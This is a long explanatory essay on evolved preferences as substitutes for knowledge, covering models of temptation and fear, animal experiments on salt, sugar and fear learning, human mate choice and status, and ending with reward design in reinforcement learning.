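Samuelson and Swinkels' fourth example illustrates this with numbers. The agent's chance of success if she refuses is always 1/2, but her signal about it is useless and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She knows her exact chance of success if she accepts, *p*. For a hunt, *p* is equally likely to be any value from 1/8 to 1. For a steak at hand, it ranges only from 3/8 to 3/4. The average is 9/16 in both cases. She treats every signal as the true chance of success.

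Suppose she has a push of strength *k* towards accepting. When she is indifferent, her signal about refusing is *p* + *k*, which can't exceed 1, so *p* is at most 1 − *k*. When she is indifferent about a hunt, *p* therefore averages (1/8 + 1 − *k*)/2, which equals the true value of refusing, 1/2, when *k* is 1/8. For a steak at hand and a push of at least 1/4, the average is (3/8 + 1 − *k*)/2, which equals 1/2 when *k* is 3/8. The best liking is therefore *y* = 1/8, and *z* must be −1/4 for *y* − *z* to equal 3/8.

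| | Steak to be hunted | Steak at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Best push towards accepting | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Success with no push | 0.599 | 0.547 |
| Success with the best push | 0.603 | 0.566 |
| Success with full knowledge | 0.643 | 0.583 |

The steak at hand needs three times as strong a push as the hunt, although in both cases accepting is equally valuable on average and she knows *p* exactly. Knowing *p* is more useful for hunts because they vary more. The worst hunt gives her a 1/8 chance of success, so she gains a lot by refusing it. The worst steak at hand gives her 3/8, which is not much worse than going without.

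The penalty helps her only a little here. If the two decisions are equally common, the best single liking is about 0.27, which raises her average chance of success from 0.573 to 0.581. Adding the penalty raises it to 0.584, so the single liking alone provides nearly three quarters of the total gain.

When accepting is harmful on average, the best *z* can be positive. Reversing the example, Samuelson and Swinkels get *y* = −1/8 and *z* = 1/4, so the agent enjoys turning down a bad thing in front of her. They expect penalties for refusing good things to be common, partly because people tend to decide about eating with the food in view. They also suggest that selection made us notice the options we judge least accurately, since a built-in reward or penalty helps most with those. Their support for this is mainly introspection and familiar cases, such as cashews being harder to resist on the coffee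 table than in the pantry.

### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

The penalty explains why someone might regret entering a restaurant even though she ate what she wanted there. Suppose a diner with the utilities from the example thinks her chance of success is 0.5 if she eats steak and 0.7 if she eats salad. At home, with the steak out of sight in the freezer, the salad is worth 0.7 to her and the steak 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so she eats the salad. In a steakhouse, the penalty reduces the salad's value to 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, while the steak is still worth 0.625, so she eats the steak. She is 0.075 worse off than at home and would give up that much utility to stay away.

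Now suppose she thinks her chances are 0.4 with steak and 0.8 with salad. In the steakhouse, the salad is worth 0.55 and the steak 0.525, so she resists the steak. The same salad would be worth 0.8 at home, so she would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid the steakhouse, even though she knows she would resist the steak there.

Economists most often explain problems of self-control by present bias, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Suppose another diner likes steak just as much and has no penalty, but counts everything in the future at a third of its value. The pleasure of a steak at hand is immediate and survival is not, so she eats it when 1/8 + δ/3 > 0, which is the same as 3/8 + δ > 0. With a hunt, both the meal and survival lie in the future, so the discount shrinks them equally and her push remains 1/8. She hunts and eats on exactly the same occasions as the diner with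 the penalty. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore suggest that present bias may have evolved to make up for poor information.

Planning ahead, both diners would give up 0.075 to avoid the steakhouse if they expected to give in and eat the steak. They differ when they expect to resist. The impatient diner would then give up nothing, because a steak she doesn't eat leaves her no worse off.

A drawback of the penalty is that the agent may give something up to avoid temptation. If the diner would have refused the steak anyway, eating a worse meal at home lowers her chance of success by 0.2 with no benefit. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate the best *z* for an agent who doesn't choose which situation she is in. The best penalty might be smaller for an agent who does.

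People seem to behave like the diner with the penalty. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, had 120 people watch a changing number on a screen for about 45 minutes and paid them for reporting it correctly when asked. They could give up part of their pay to read another participant's strange personal story. Before starting, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task. Depending on how strictly one counts, 23% to 36% ranked no access first, the choice second and guaranteed access last. Almost all of this group expected to resist, and only one of those who then faced the choice read the story. Only 2.5% of participants gave the ranking that ordinary present bias predicts.

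This is good evidence that people sometimes want to remove temptations they would resist, but the desire was often weak. Of the 43 people who initially gave this ranking, 58% would give up at least some money or time to have the choice removed. The average amount was worth about 14 cents.

Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, found larger sums with food. They gave hungry dieters $10 and asked how much they would pay to have a tempting food replaced by a less tempting one for half an hour. The average bid was $1.57. Another group, who would lose a $15 bonus if they ate the food, bid $2.85 on average, and none of them ate it. The diner with the penalty would also give up more as the loss from giving in grew, up to the full 0.25. But a dieter who wasn't sure of resisting would bid more to protect the bonus even if resisting was painless.

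These experiments can't show where the discomfort comes from. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) attribute it to mental effort, and link self-control to brain areas that register how unpleasant such effort is. Raio and Glimcher also found that dieters who had just held an arm in ice water bid $3.38, which mental effort explains better than a fixed penalty does. However, effort alone doesn't explain why it is hard to refuse steak and easy to refuse cold porridge.

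### Does visible food make people eat more?

If selection attached a penalty to leaving visible food, people should eat more when they can see it. Many studies of food cues test this only indirectly. *Brain Activity Associated With Regulating Food Cravings* describes a meta-analysis in which responses to food cues, including craving, had a correlation of 0.33 with eating or weight. The correlation was about the same whether or not an actual food cue had brought on the craving, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing food. *Food-related attentional bias* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that people who paid more attention to food cues ate only slightly more. The correlation was 0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how much they ate.

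Experiments on rats show more clearly that cues can cause eating, but they support a rival explanation, that the response is learned. According to *A Cognitive Profile of Obesity and Its Translation into New Interventions*, rats eat more in places where they have previously had tasty food, even when they are full and the food on offer is plain chow. The rats could not have inherited a response to a particular cage, so they must have learned to associate it with eating.

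Cues may also work by increasing impatience or weakening self-control. *Food Cue Reactivity Meets the Reinforcer Pathology Model* (Musquez and Rasmussen, 2024) reports that cues associated with Oreo cookies made rats discount delayed rewards more steeply. *The effects of exposure to appetitive cues on inhibitory control* (Jones, Robinson and colleagues) found that food and alcohol cues slightly weakened people's ability to hold back a response, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

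All these accounts predict that people will eat more when food is in view, so confirming this wouldn't favour Samuelson and Swinkels' account over the others. A better test would compare foods whose value people judge accurately with foods whose value they misjudge. Only Samuelson and Swinkels' account predicts that, other things being equal, leaving the misjudged foods uneaten should feel worse.

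### Mistakes that kill before they teach

Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, but few are afraid of mushrooms, which can also kill. Samuelson and Swinkels attribute the difference to what a person can learn from a mistake. In their example, each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite and is otherwise uneventful. Eating a poisonous mushroom is twice as likely to kill, and it makes those who survive very ill.

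Suppose a forager correctly estimates a 5% chance that a swamp has snakes and a 5% chance that a kind of mushroom is poisonous. Over a lifetime, the swamp is far more dangerous. If it has snakes, each crossing has a 0.1% chance of killing her, so if she means to cross a thousand times, her risk of dying from a bite is 0.05 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 3.2%. If the mushrooms are poisonous, the first meal has a 0.2% chance of killing her, and if she survives she will stop eating them. Her risk from the mushrooms is therefore 0.05 × 0.002, or 0.01%. She learns little from safe crossings, since a hundred of them should lower her estimate of the chance of snakes only from 5% to about 4.5%.

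Selection should therefore make her most afraid of dangers that she could underestimate until they killed her. Samuelson and Swinkels say that even a fairly small chance of snakes makes it worth keeping her out, but that depends on what she would gain by crossing. With these numbers, selection would favor a fear that kept her out only if a thousand crossings, leaving aside the risk of snakes, would raise her expected offspring by less than about 3%.

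This also explains why reassurance doesn't remove the fear. In the model, a fear is an aversion to an action. If someone tells the forager that the swamp is safe, δ rises but *y* stays the same. She may decide to cross, but she will still dislike doing it. In psychology, Ohman and Mineka (2001) similarly propose in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that mammals have an evolved fear system that reacts automatically to certain ancient dangers and is largely beyond the control of thought.

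### Learning fear from others

An animal that can't safely learn about snakes from its own mistakes can still learn from another animal's fright. Rayo and Robson sketch how much it should be influenced. Two animals choose in turn, and the second sees what the first did but not what the first observed. Suppose they are deciding how far to keep from something. If the first keeps a distance *x₁* and the second's own observation suggests *t₂*, the best distance for the second is

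*x₂* = [(*r* + 1)/(*r* + 2)] *x₁* + [1/(*r* + 2)] *t₂*,

where *r* is the precision of the ancestral information divided by that of one animal's observation. The ancestral information doesn't appear separately because the first animal's choice already reflects it.

If the ancestral information is worthless, *r* is zero and the second animal gives equal weight to the other's choice and its own observation. The weight on the other's choice rises towards 1 as the ancestral information becomes more precise. (A footnote in the 2012 draft mistakenly says it decreases.) Suppose the first animal keeps 12 metres away and the second's own observation suggests 3 metres. The second should keep 7.5 metres away if *r* is 0, 9 metres if *r* is 1 and about 11.6 metres if *r* is 18.

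Rayo and Robson apply this to experiments in which monkeys learned to fear snakes, but not flowers, by watching other monkeys. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake and were not afraid of toy ones. They filmed two other monkeys reacting in terror to snakes, then edited the film so that the same terror seemed directed at either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each of the 22 watched one version over 12 sessions. Cook and Mineka then placed a toy snake or flowers between the monkey and some food, timed how long it took to reach for the food, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Monkeys that had watched the snake version became slower and more distressed when they saw the toy snake, while those that had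 watched the flower version showed no fear of flowers.

In a second experiment, 20 monkeys each watched film of another monkey that was terrified of either a toy crocodile or a toy rabbit and calm with the other toy. Those that saw terror at the crocodile learned to fear it, but those that saw terror at the rabbit learned to fear neither toy. Seeing a frightened monkey is therefore not enough to make monkeys fear reptile-like objects. Cook and Mineka had earlier found that monkeys learned roughly as quickly from flowers as from toy snakes when these signalled a reward, so the monkeys could evidently notice and remember the flowers.

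These results fit a built-in readiness to learn some fears better than they fit Rayo and Robson's formula. In the formula, the weight on the other animal's choice never falls below one half. A monkey that saw another terrified of flowers should therefore have become at least half as wary as the one it watched, but Cook and Mineka's monkeys showed no significant fear of flowers.

The content of the ancestral information may matter more than its precision. Suppose that one snake in ten is dangerous but only one flower in 10,000, and that another monkey is 50 times as likely to panic at something dangerous as at something harmless. After seeing the panic, an observer that took all this into account would put the chance of danger at about 85% for the snake and 0.5% for the flower. Selection could produce much the same behaviour by giving monkeys a faint dislike of snakes that keeps them from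 food only after they have seen another monkey panic at a snake. This would also explain why monkeys raised in a laboratory start out unafraid of snakes.

The evidence from people is mixed. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) describe studies in which learned fears of snakes and angry faces lasted longer than learned fears of flowers and happy faces. Cook and Mineka note that some attempts to replicate such results failed, and that adults have already heard a good deal about snakes. Their own monkeys had no such background, so an inherited difference is a much more likely explanation for their results. But they had little direct evidence that snakes preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, and even less that crocodiles did. They suggest testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. These primates should learn to fear snakes no more easily than flowers.

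## What shows that likings for food, sex and status are built in?

If organisms have built-in likings because they can't work out what raises fitness, they should be born liking things whose effects on fitness they couldn't discover in time, and learn to like things whose effects show up quickly. A forager doesn't need an inborn liking for one fishing spot, because she can find out in an afternoon whether it is any good, though only if she already wants fish.

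An animal can learn from the results of its actions only if it already wants some results more than others. A rat learns to press a lever for food because it already likes eating, and it could hardly have learned to like eating by tracking how food affected its number of offspring. Selection should therefore favor liking things that an animal can detect soon after it acts and that reliably led to offspring in the past.

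Experiments can show that a liking is inborn by removing every chance to learn it. It is harder to show that the liking evolved because organisms do not know what raises fitness. We would also expect an inborn liking for salt if likings simply reflected a good's value, or if our likings were left over from ancestors too simple to have beliefs.

### Rats that want salt before they know it is good

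Land animals lose sodium every day, and their hormones can only slow the loss. Most plants contain little sodium, and rain, rivers and lakes contain almost none. According to the review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, many land animals, including our ancestors, have therefore lived with a mild but constant shortage. Laboratory rats get enough salt in their food, so an experimenter can make a rat short of sodium for the first time and see what it does before it has had a chance to learn.

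Robinson and Berridge did this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They fitted each rat with a tube for squirting liquid into its mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall shortly before each squirt of a solution three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

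After at least 50 squirts of this kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers again but squirted nothing. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and almost entirely ignored the third, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

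None of these rats had ever tasted salt while short of sodium. The salt lever had always come before a taste they found disgusting, so no memory of past rewards could have made it attractive. When they tasted the salt again later that day, they mostly reacted as rats do to pleasant tastes, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. The lever lost much of its appeal after the rats had spent several days restoring their sodium.

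The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, knowledge they could not have inherited, but they had not learned from experience that salt was worth having. In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, foragers likewise inherit their likings for foods and learn where to find them.

The rats don't seem to have been able to reason from their need for salt. Robinson and Berridge note earlier experiments in which newly salt-depleted rats failed to repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. Rats do better when there is a distinctive cue. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes depleted rats that sought out and drank a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt but no longer contained any. This is roughly what one would expect if a liking stands in for knowledge, so that the rat is drawn to signs of salt without working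 out that salt would now do it good.

A built-in liking can still change with experience. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found that rats ordinarily prefer mildly salty water to plain water and avoid very salty water. A single day of drinking either kind of salty water changed their later preferences, but a day without water or a day of salty food did not.

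### Taste as an early sign of what the body needs

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning suggests what the rats might have inherited. In this theory, the body has a target level for something like sodium, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to the target. Swallowed sodium takes time to reach the blood, so the animal uses taste as an early estimate of the change to come. The reward from a mouthful is then

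D(*H*) − D(*H* + *K*),

where *H* is the current level, *K* is the change that the taste predicts, and D measures how far a level is from the target.

Suppose that D is the square of the distance from the target and that a salty mouthful predicts a gain of two units. A rat that is five units short expects its distance to fall from 5 to 3, so the reward is 25 − 9 = 16. A rat already at its target expects to overshoot by two units, so its reward is 0 − 4 = −4. The same taste is attractive to the first rat and unpleasant to the second, and neither has to learn anything new when its condition changes.

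*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* applies this theory to sodium. The simulated animals approach or avoid salty water depending on its concentration, as real ones do. The model also reproduces the results of experiments in which salt goes straight into the stomach, which older theories based only on the reduction of bodily need could not explain. To do so, it has to assume that taste predicts changes inside the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds that the appetite for sodium depends on both its taste and a shortage of it in the body, and that disrupting either one weakens the appetite.

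The theory also shows a gap in the evidence from Robinson and Berridge's rats. Those rats had swallowed salt many times while their sodium was normal, so they could in principle have learned that a salty taste means more sodium. If so, they needed to inherit only the target, but they may have inherited the link between taste and sodium as well. Brain research makes some inherited wiring likely. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* describes one group of neurons in mice that increases sodium intake when experimenters switch it on, and another that makes very salty water more tolerable. Either way, the rat wants something much more immediate than descendants.

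### Learning which food cures an illness

Rats need thiamine (vitamin B1) just as they need sodium, but they seem to meet this need mainly by learning. *Perinatal consumption of a thermally processed diet alters feeding behavior* cites a classic experiment in which rats short of thiamine preferred a diet with the vitamin added. The usual explanation is that animals connect a food's taste and smell with its effects. Paul Rozin's experiments in the 1960s suggested that much of this preference is avoidance. A rat that becomes ill on a deficient diet comes to dislike it, much as it would dislike a poison, and turns to unfamiliar food.

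Rats probably have an inborn liking for salt but not for foods containing thiamine because sodium has a distinctive taste, while no single taste reliably marks the foods that contain thiamine. Selection can't build in a liking for something the animal can't detect. The speed of feedback can't be the whole difference. A sick rat soon feels better after eating food with thiamine, which fits the prediction, but a rat short of sodium would also recover after eating salt, so it could have learned about salt in the same way.

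The comparison counts against the idea that value alone determines which likings are inborn, because a rat will die without either nutrient. It doesn't show that ignorance alone determines them either, since the rat knows no more about thiamine than about sodium. It suggests that selection builds in a specific liking where there is a reliable sign, and otherwise leaves the animal to learn from something more general, such as a dislike of feeling ill. That dislike is also built in. Without it, a rat would have no reason to give up a diet that was making it ill.

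It can be hard to tell whether an animal has chosen a food for its nutrients. *Perinatal consumption of a thermally processed diet alters feeding behavior* reports an experiment in which mice offered a standard diet and a baked one came to prefer the standard diet. Baking destroys some nutrients, including thiamine, but it also changes the flavour, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes on the mice's preference.

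### Sugar without sweetness

Experiments on sugar help to show whether animals find the sweet taste rewarding, the energy that arrives later, or both. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water. This suggests that the inborn liking isn't only for sweetness.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a later experiment of the same type. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness got sugar on one side of the cage and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, on the other, on alternate days. Two groups later showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the side where the sugar had been. A third group, which lacked a particular type of neuron in the hypothalamus, showed no preference (50%). The reward from sugar's arrival in the body therefore seems to depend on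 these neurons.

This second kind of reward takes longer to act. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reviews experiments on mice that lack parts of the sweet receptor. These mice show no preference for artificial sweeteners, but in tests lasting a day or two they still prefer concentrated sugar solutions, if less strongly than normal mice. Tests this long give them time to connect other features of the liquid, such as its smell or texture, with what happens after they drink it.

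Mice learn about fat in much the same way. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice given a choice between an artificial sweetener and a fatty liquid preferred the sweetener at first. Their preference changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They made the same switch when the alternative was sugar with as many calories, so they can't have been responding only to the amount of energy.

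A mouse thus has at least two built-in rewards for eating. Taste acts within seconds and influences whether the mouse takes another mouthful. Signals from the gut act later, and the mouse learns from them which tastes and places to return to. Any offspring come weeks later, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a mouse learns about food from having them. This is strong evidence that selection attaches likings to early signs of success, as the ignorance account predicts.

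It is much weaker evidence about why these likings are built in. One could say that a mouse likes food because it presumably has no idea of descendants, and so could not want them instead. This is the explanation from ignorance in its most extreme form. But nobody can test it by varying a mouse's understanding of reproduction to see whether its appetite changes. The closest comparison is between nutrients, where the presence of a reliable taste seems to matter at least as much as the animal's ignorance.

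### Could anyone learn that sex leads to births?

An animal first mates before it has any offspring, so it can't have learned from its own young that mating is worthwhile. Many insects never get the chance to learn this, because they die before their eggs hatch. The animal must already have some want or impulse, either for mating itself or for something that leads to it, such as touch.

A person who wanted only to have children, and had to discover where they came from, would have very poor evidence. At Samuelson and Swinkels' figure of about a 2% chance of a birth per encounter, a woman who had sex 50 times would still have a 36% chance of no birth. If she did conceive and kept having sex twice a week, she would have sex about 75 more times before the child was born. She would also have little to compare her experience with if nearly every adult she knew was having sex too.

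The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth has argued that humans are the only animals that know that sex makes babies. Other animals can reproduce without knowing this. It would be hard to prove that no ape has ever made the connection, but an ape would have to link two events months apart, through a process it can't see and with no one to explain it.

People can share what they notice, and they don't need schooling to know that sex has something to do with babies, but their beliefs about the details vary. In a number of societies in lowland South America, people believe that a child can have more than one biological father, with several men's semen building up the same child. Anthropologists call this belief partible paternity. It is wrong, but since most sex doesn't lead to pregnancy, it is reasonable to suppose that making a baby takes many encounters.

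Someone may know that sex leads to children without knowing how the odds change with a partner's age or health, or which encounter led to conception. A liking for sex could make up for this ignorance. But sexual desire is much older than knowledge of its consequences, so in people it may also be a leftover that selection hasn't had time to weaken.

The evidence is better at ruling out a purely learned desire for sex. Someone might learn to want sex because it brings affection or gifts, but the first animals to mate had no such reasons. Animals almost certainly don't know the consequences of mating, while in people such ignorance is one of several possible explanations for the desire.

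### The smell of a compatible partner

Rayo and Robson's example of attractive smells could provide a more precise test, because nobody can observe a partner's immune genes. The relevant genes belong to the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), which helps the immune system recognise infections. Partners are compatible when they have different versions of these genes, since their children may resist a wider range of diseases.

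In *MHC-dependent mate preferences in humans* (1995), Claus Wedekind and colleagues had male students each wear a T-shirt for two nights. The next day, female students smelled six of these shirts and rated how pleasant each one was. Discover's *Scent of a Man* also mentions a seventh, unworn shirt for comparison. The women preferred the smell of men whose MHC genes differed from their own, and these smells more often reminded them of present or past partners. Women taking oral contraceptives had the opposite preference.

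Later research has not supported this as a general rule. In *MHC-associated odour preferences and human mate choice*, Havlíček, Winternitz and Roberts combined the results available up to April 2019. If people prefer partners with different genes, genetic similarity should correlate negatively with attraction. The average correlations were all close to zero, and the interval around each one included zero.

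| What the studies measured | Results (studies) | Average correlation with MHC similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for a person's smell | 23 (10) | −0.020 | −0.064 to 0.023 |
| Choice of partner, using data from across the genome | 17 (6) | −0.027 | −0.067 to 0.013 |
| Sexual satisfaction in couples | 9 (3) | −0.078 | −0.180 to 0.023 |
| All forms of mate selection, without women on hormonal contraception | 55 (26) | 0.012 | −0.046 to 0.070 |

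Leaving out women on hormonal contraception hardly changed the result for smell, which became −0.024. The figure for sexual satisfaction is the largest but the least reliable. The first study found a much stronger effect than the later, larger ones, and Havlíček and colleagues found signs that small studies with negative results had not been published.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Patterns of MHC-dependent mate selection in humans and nonhuman primates*, also found no consistent preference for people with different MHC genes. According to Havlíček and colleagues, it did find a moderate preference for people whose own two sets of MHC genes differ from each other. Real couples had somewhat more similar MHC genes than chance would predict, probably because people in mixed populations tend to marry within their own ethnic group.

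Some studies have still found positive results. In *Human leukocyte antigen similarity decreases partners' and strangers' body odor attractiveness*, researchers tested the genes of couples and had each person smell samples from their partner and three strangers. Genetic similarity made a smell less attractive to women who weren't using hormonal contraception but made no clear difference to men. The University of Eastern Finland's *Sexual selection human odour-based mating preferences do not guarantee gamete-level compatibility* reports that women preferred the smell of men with similar genes, but sperm from men with different genes swam better in fluid from the women's ovaries. If that is right, the body may favour a compatible partner at a later stage than attraction.

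Havlíček and colleagues suggest that MHC genes vary so much in large populations that almost any unrelated partner is different enough. People might avoid only those who are very similar, which would matter more in the small communities where our ancestors lived. But researchers have studied mostly people of European descent. The only study from small-scale societies that Havlíček and colleagues knew of found that the MHC genes of South American Indian couples were no more different than chance would predict. It used a coarse test of the genes and was too small to detect anything but strong effects.

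This example should not count as evidence for built-in likings, at least for now. The theory therefore loses what would have been one of the few human likings that clearly reflected a fact nobody could observe. The desire for sex itself is much better established, but it tells us less about what kind of ignorance explains it.

### Do men with high status have more children?

Before asking whether people are born wanting status, we need to know whether status has helped them reproduce. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They measured status by physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. They measured reproduction by men's success in finding mates, their wives' age, health or productivity, and the number and survival of their children. They left out industrial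 societies because contraception and modern medicine could hide the link between status and reproduction.

The average correlation was 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.31. The correlation between status and the number of surviving children was about 0.30 in societies where some men had several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Suppose the standard deviation in the number of surviving children is three. A man whose status is one standard deviation above average would then have, on average, about 0.9 more surviving children than the average man in societies where some men have several wives, and about 0.6 more in monogamous ones. Selection could easily act on a difference of this size if it persisted over many generations.

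Status seems to matter more for other male primates than for men. The correlation between rank and mating success in those primates was about 0.66, compared with about 0.20 for status and mating success among men in societies where men can have several wives. The paper's abstract gives the primate correlation as 0.80, but that figure is on a transformed scale called Fisher's *z*.

The relationship was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18), so it doesn't seem to be a recent product of farming and inherited land. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure is based on only 15 results. The relationship also didn't differ significantly by whether a man's status came from strength, hunting, wealth or influence. This is consistent with the idea that people inherit a liking for respect and learn what earns it locally.

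Studies of single societies suggest how status might lead to more children. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, men whom others respect for their skill or character have more children within marriage, and fewer of those children die. The main reason seems to be that these men marry women who begin having children earlier. They don't receive more food than other men. Among the BaYaka of central Africa, who have little wealth to compete over, *Polygyny without wealth* found that men with several wives have more living children for their age and tend to receive more gifts in an experimental game.

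All of these results are correlations. A healthy man may have both more respect and more children because of his health, and a man with many children may gain allies through them. Physical traits associated with status don't always predict more children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* found that masculine traits, taken together, predicted success in mating but not the number of children or their survival. It had far fewer results on children than on mating, so it could have missed an effect.

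von Rueden and Jaeggi also studied only men. They point out that women in nonindustrial societies often have important roles in making decisions and settling conflicts, and that women may want status for different reasons. For men at least, the evidence makes status a plausible intermediate good, though a weaker one than food or sex. It doesn't show that men are born wanting it.

### Is status an end or a means?

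In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) argue that people want status for its own sake. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone, which excludes power based on threats. They set four tests for their claim: having status should affect long-term well-being, people should pursue it in many ways, the desire for it should not derive from another motive, and that desire should appear in people of all kinds.

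In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people with higher status tended to be happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students became happier if their status rose when they left university for work, and less happy if it fell. In a survey of over 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than any other need measured. However, the survey measured respect by asking people whether they were treated with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and the second question comes close to asking whether they felt good.

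People are also willing to give up money for status. In one survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would forgo a pay rise for a better job title. In other surveys, many people preferred to have less overall if it meant having more than others. This preference was strongest for visible things such as income and looks, and weakest for holiday time.

But these choices don't show that people want status for itself. A better title may help someone get her next job, and being better-looking than one's rivals matters more for finding a partner than being good-looking in absolute terms. Economists have often treated status as a means to other ends. In a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, people care about their relative wealth because it determines whom they can marry, not because they enjoy being ahead.

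Anderson and colleagues test their claim against a different view, that people seek status in order to belong. They find that status still predicts well-being, self-esteem and depression among people who feel equally accepted by others. People also do things for status that may make them less liked, such as boasting or refusing to ask for help. This is good evidence that the desire for status is not just a desire for acceptance. It is hardly evidence against the economists' view, because people with equal acceptance but different status may still differ in influence, income and choice of partners. Ruling out that view would require holding those benefits constant too.

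People everywhere could want status without the desire being inborn. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that people with high status receive attention, privileges and better access to scarce resources in all societies. These benefits alone would give almost everyone a reason to want status. A child could discover them within days, so if quick feedback leads to learning, as predicted, much of the desire for status should be learned. Samuelson and Swinkels' argument about courtship also applies here. Someone who already likes food, company and sex, and can see that respect brings them, needs no separate liking for respect.

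People's reactions to being judged are harder to explain this way. Anderson and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 208 studies that measured cortisol, a stress hormone. Cortisol rose most when others could judge the participants unfavourably, for instance while they did mental arithmetic in front of an audience. The response was more than three times as strong as in stressful situations without such judgement. In many of these experiments the audience were strangers who could do little to help or harm the participants afterwards. The reaction therefore seems to go beyond anything the participants could expect to gain or lose, much as people can fear a snake they know to be harmless.

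The reaction could still be a habit. People who have spent their lives around others whose opinions mattered may react to any audience, even one whose opinion doesn't matter, just as people respond to money almost automatically. The experiments can't distinguish such a habit from an inborn liking, because all the participants had years to acquire it. No group of people is comparable to the rats that had never been short of salt, because everyone experiences respect and contempt while growing up.

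The ignorance account suggests looking at benefits that are slow or rare, and status has some of these. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention help during famine, illness and conflict, and a father's allies may advance his children's standing long after they have grown up. A young man can't learn the value of these benefits from his own experience in time to act on it, though he may hear about them from others. A built-in liking for respect would be most useful where respect brings little at once but a lot in a bad year. If selection produced such a liking, people should still care about respect in good years, when they can see it brings them nothing.

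## Why reward a learning machine for subgoals?

A programmer can control how much a learning machine understands, as no experimenter can with a mouse, by changing how far ahead it plans or how much it can see. The programmer can then search for the rewards that suit it best. A group of computer scientists ran such experiments in 2009 and 2010 and found that a limited learner often does better by its designer's own measure if it is also rewarded for things that don't count towards that measure.

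### How credit travels back from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step it is in some state, such as a position on a grid, and takes an action, such as moving north. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The rule that sets the reward is fixed before learning starts, so it is a primary reward. From experience, the program forms learned values, estimates of the reward that will eventually follow each action in each state.

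One common method, Q-learning, changes the estimate *Q* for an action *a* in state *s* as soon as the program has taken it:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *b*)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

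Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, all estimates start at zero, and the only reward is 1 for eating at the end of a corridor. The first meal raises the estimate for eating to 0.1. The estimate for the step before the meal stays at zero, because the program took that step before learning anything about eating. On the second trip, that estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Credit moves back one step per trip, so the estimate for an action ten steps before the meal stays at zero until the eleventh trip, and until then the program reaches the food only by luck.

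A reward along the way can shorten this process. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward for winning comes at most once a game, so the designer might add a subgoal reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though she doesn't value this for its own sake. Designers usually use one reward function both to judge a program and to guide its learning, but Sorg argues for using separate ones.

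### The best reward function for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), define the optimal reward function for a learner as

*r*\* = arg max E[F(*h*)], taken over all the reward functions *r* in some set.

To score a candidate reward *r*, the designer picks an environment at random from those the learner might face and lets the learner spend a whole lifetime there, learning from *r*. The record of that lifetime is *h*, and F(*h*) is its score on the designer's objective, such as the number of meals eaten. The candidate's score is the average of F over many such lifetimes. Rewards the learner collects don't count unless they also raise F.

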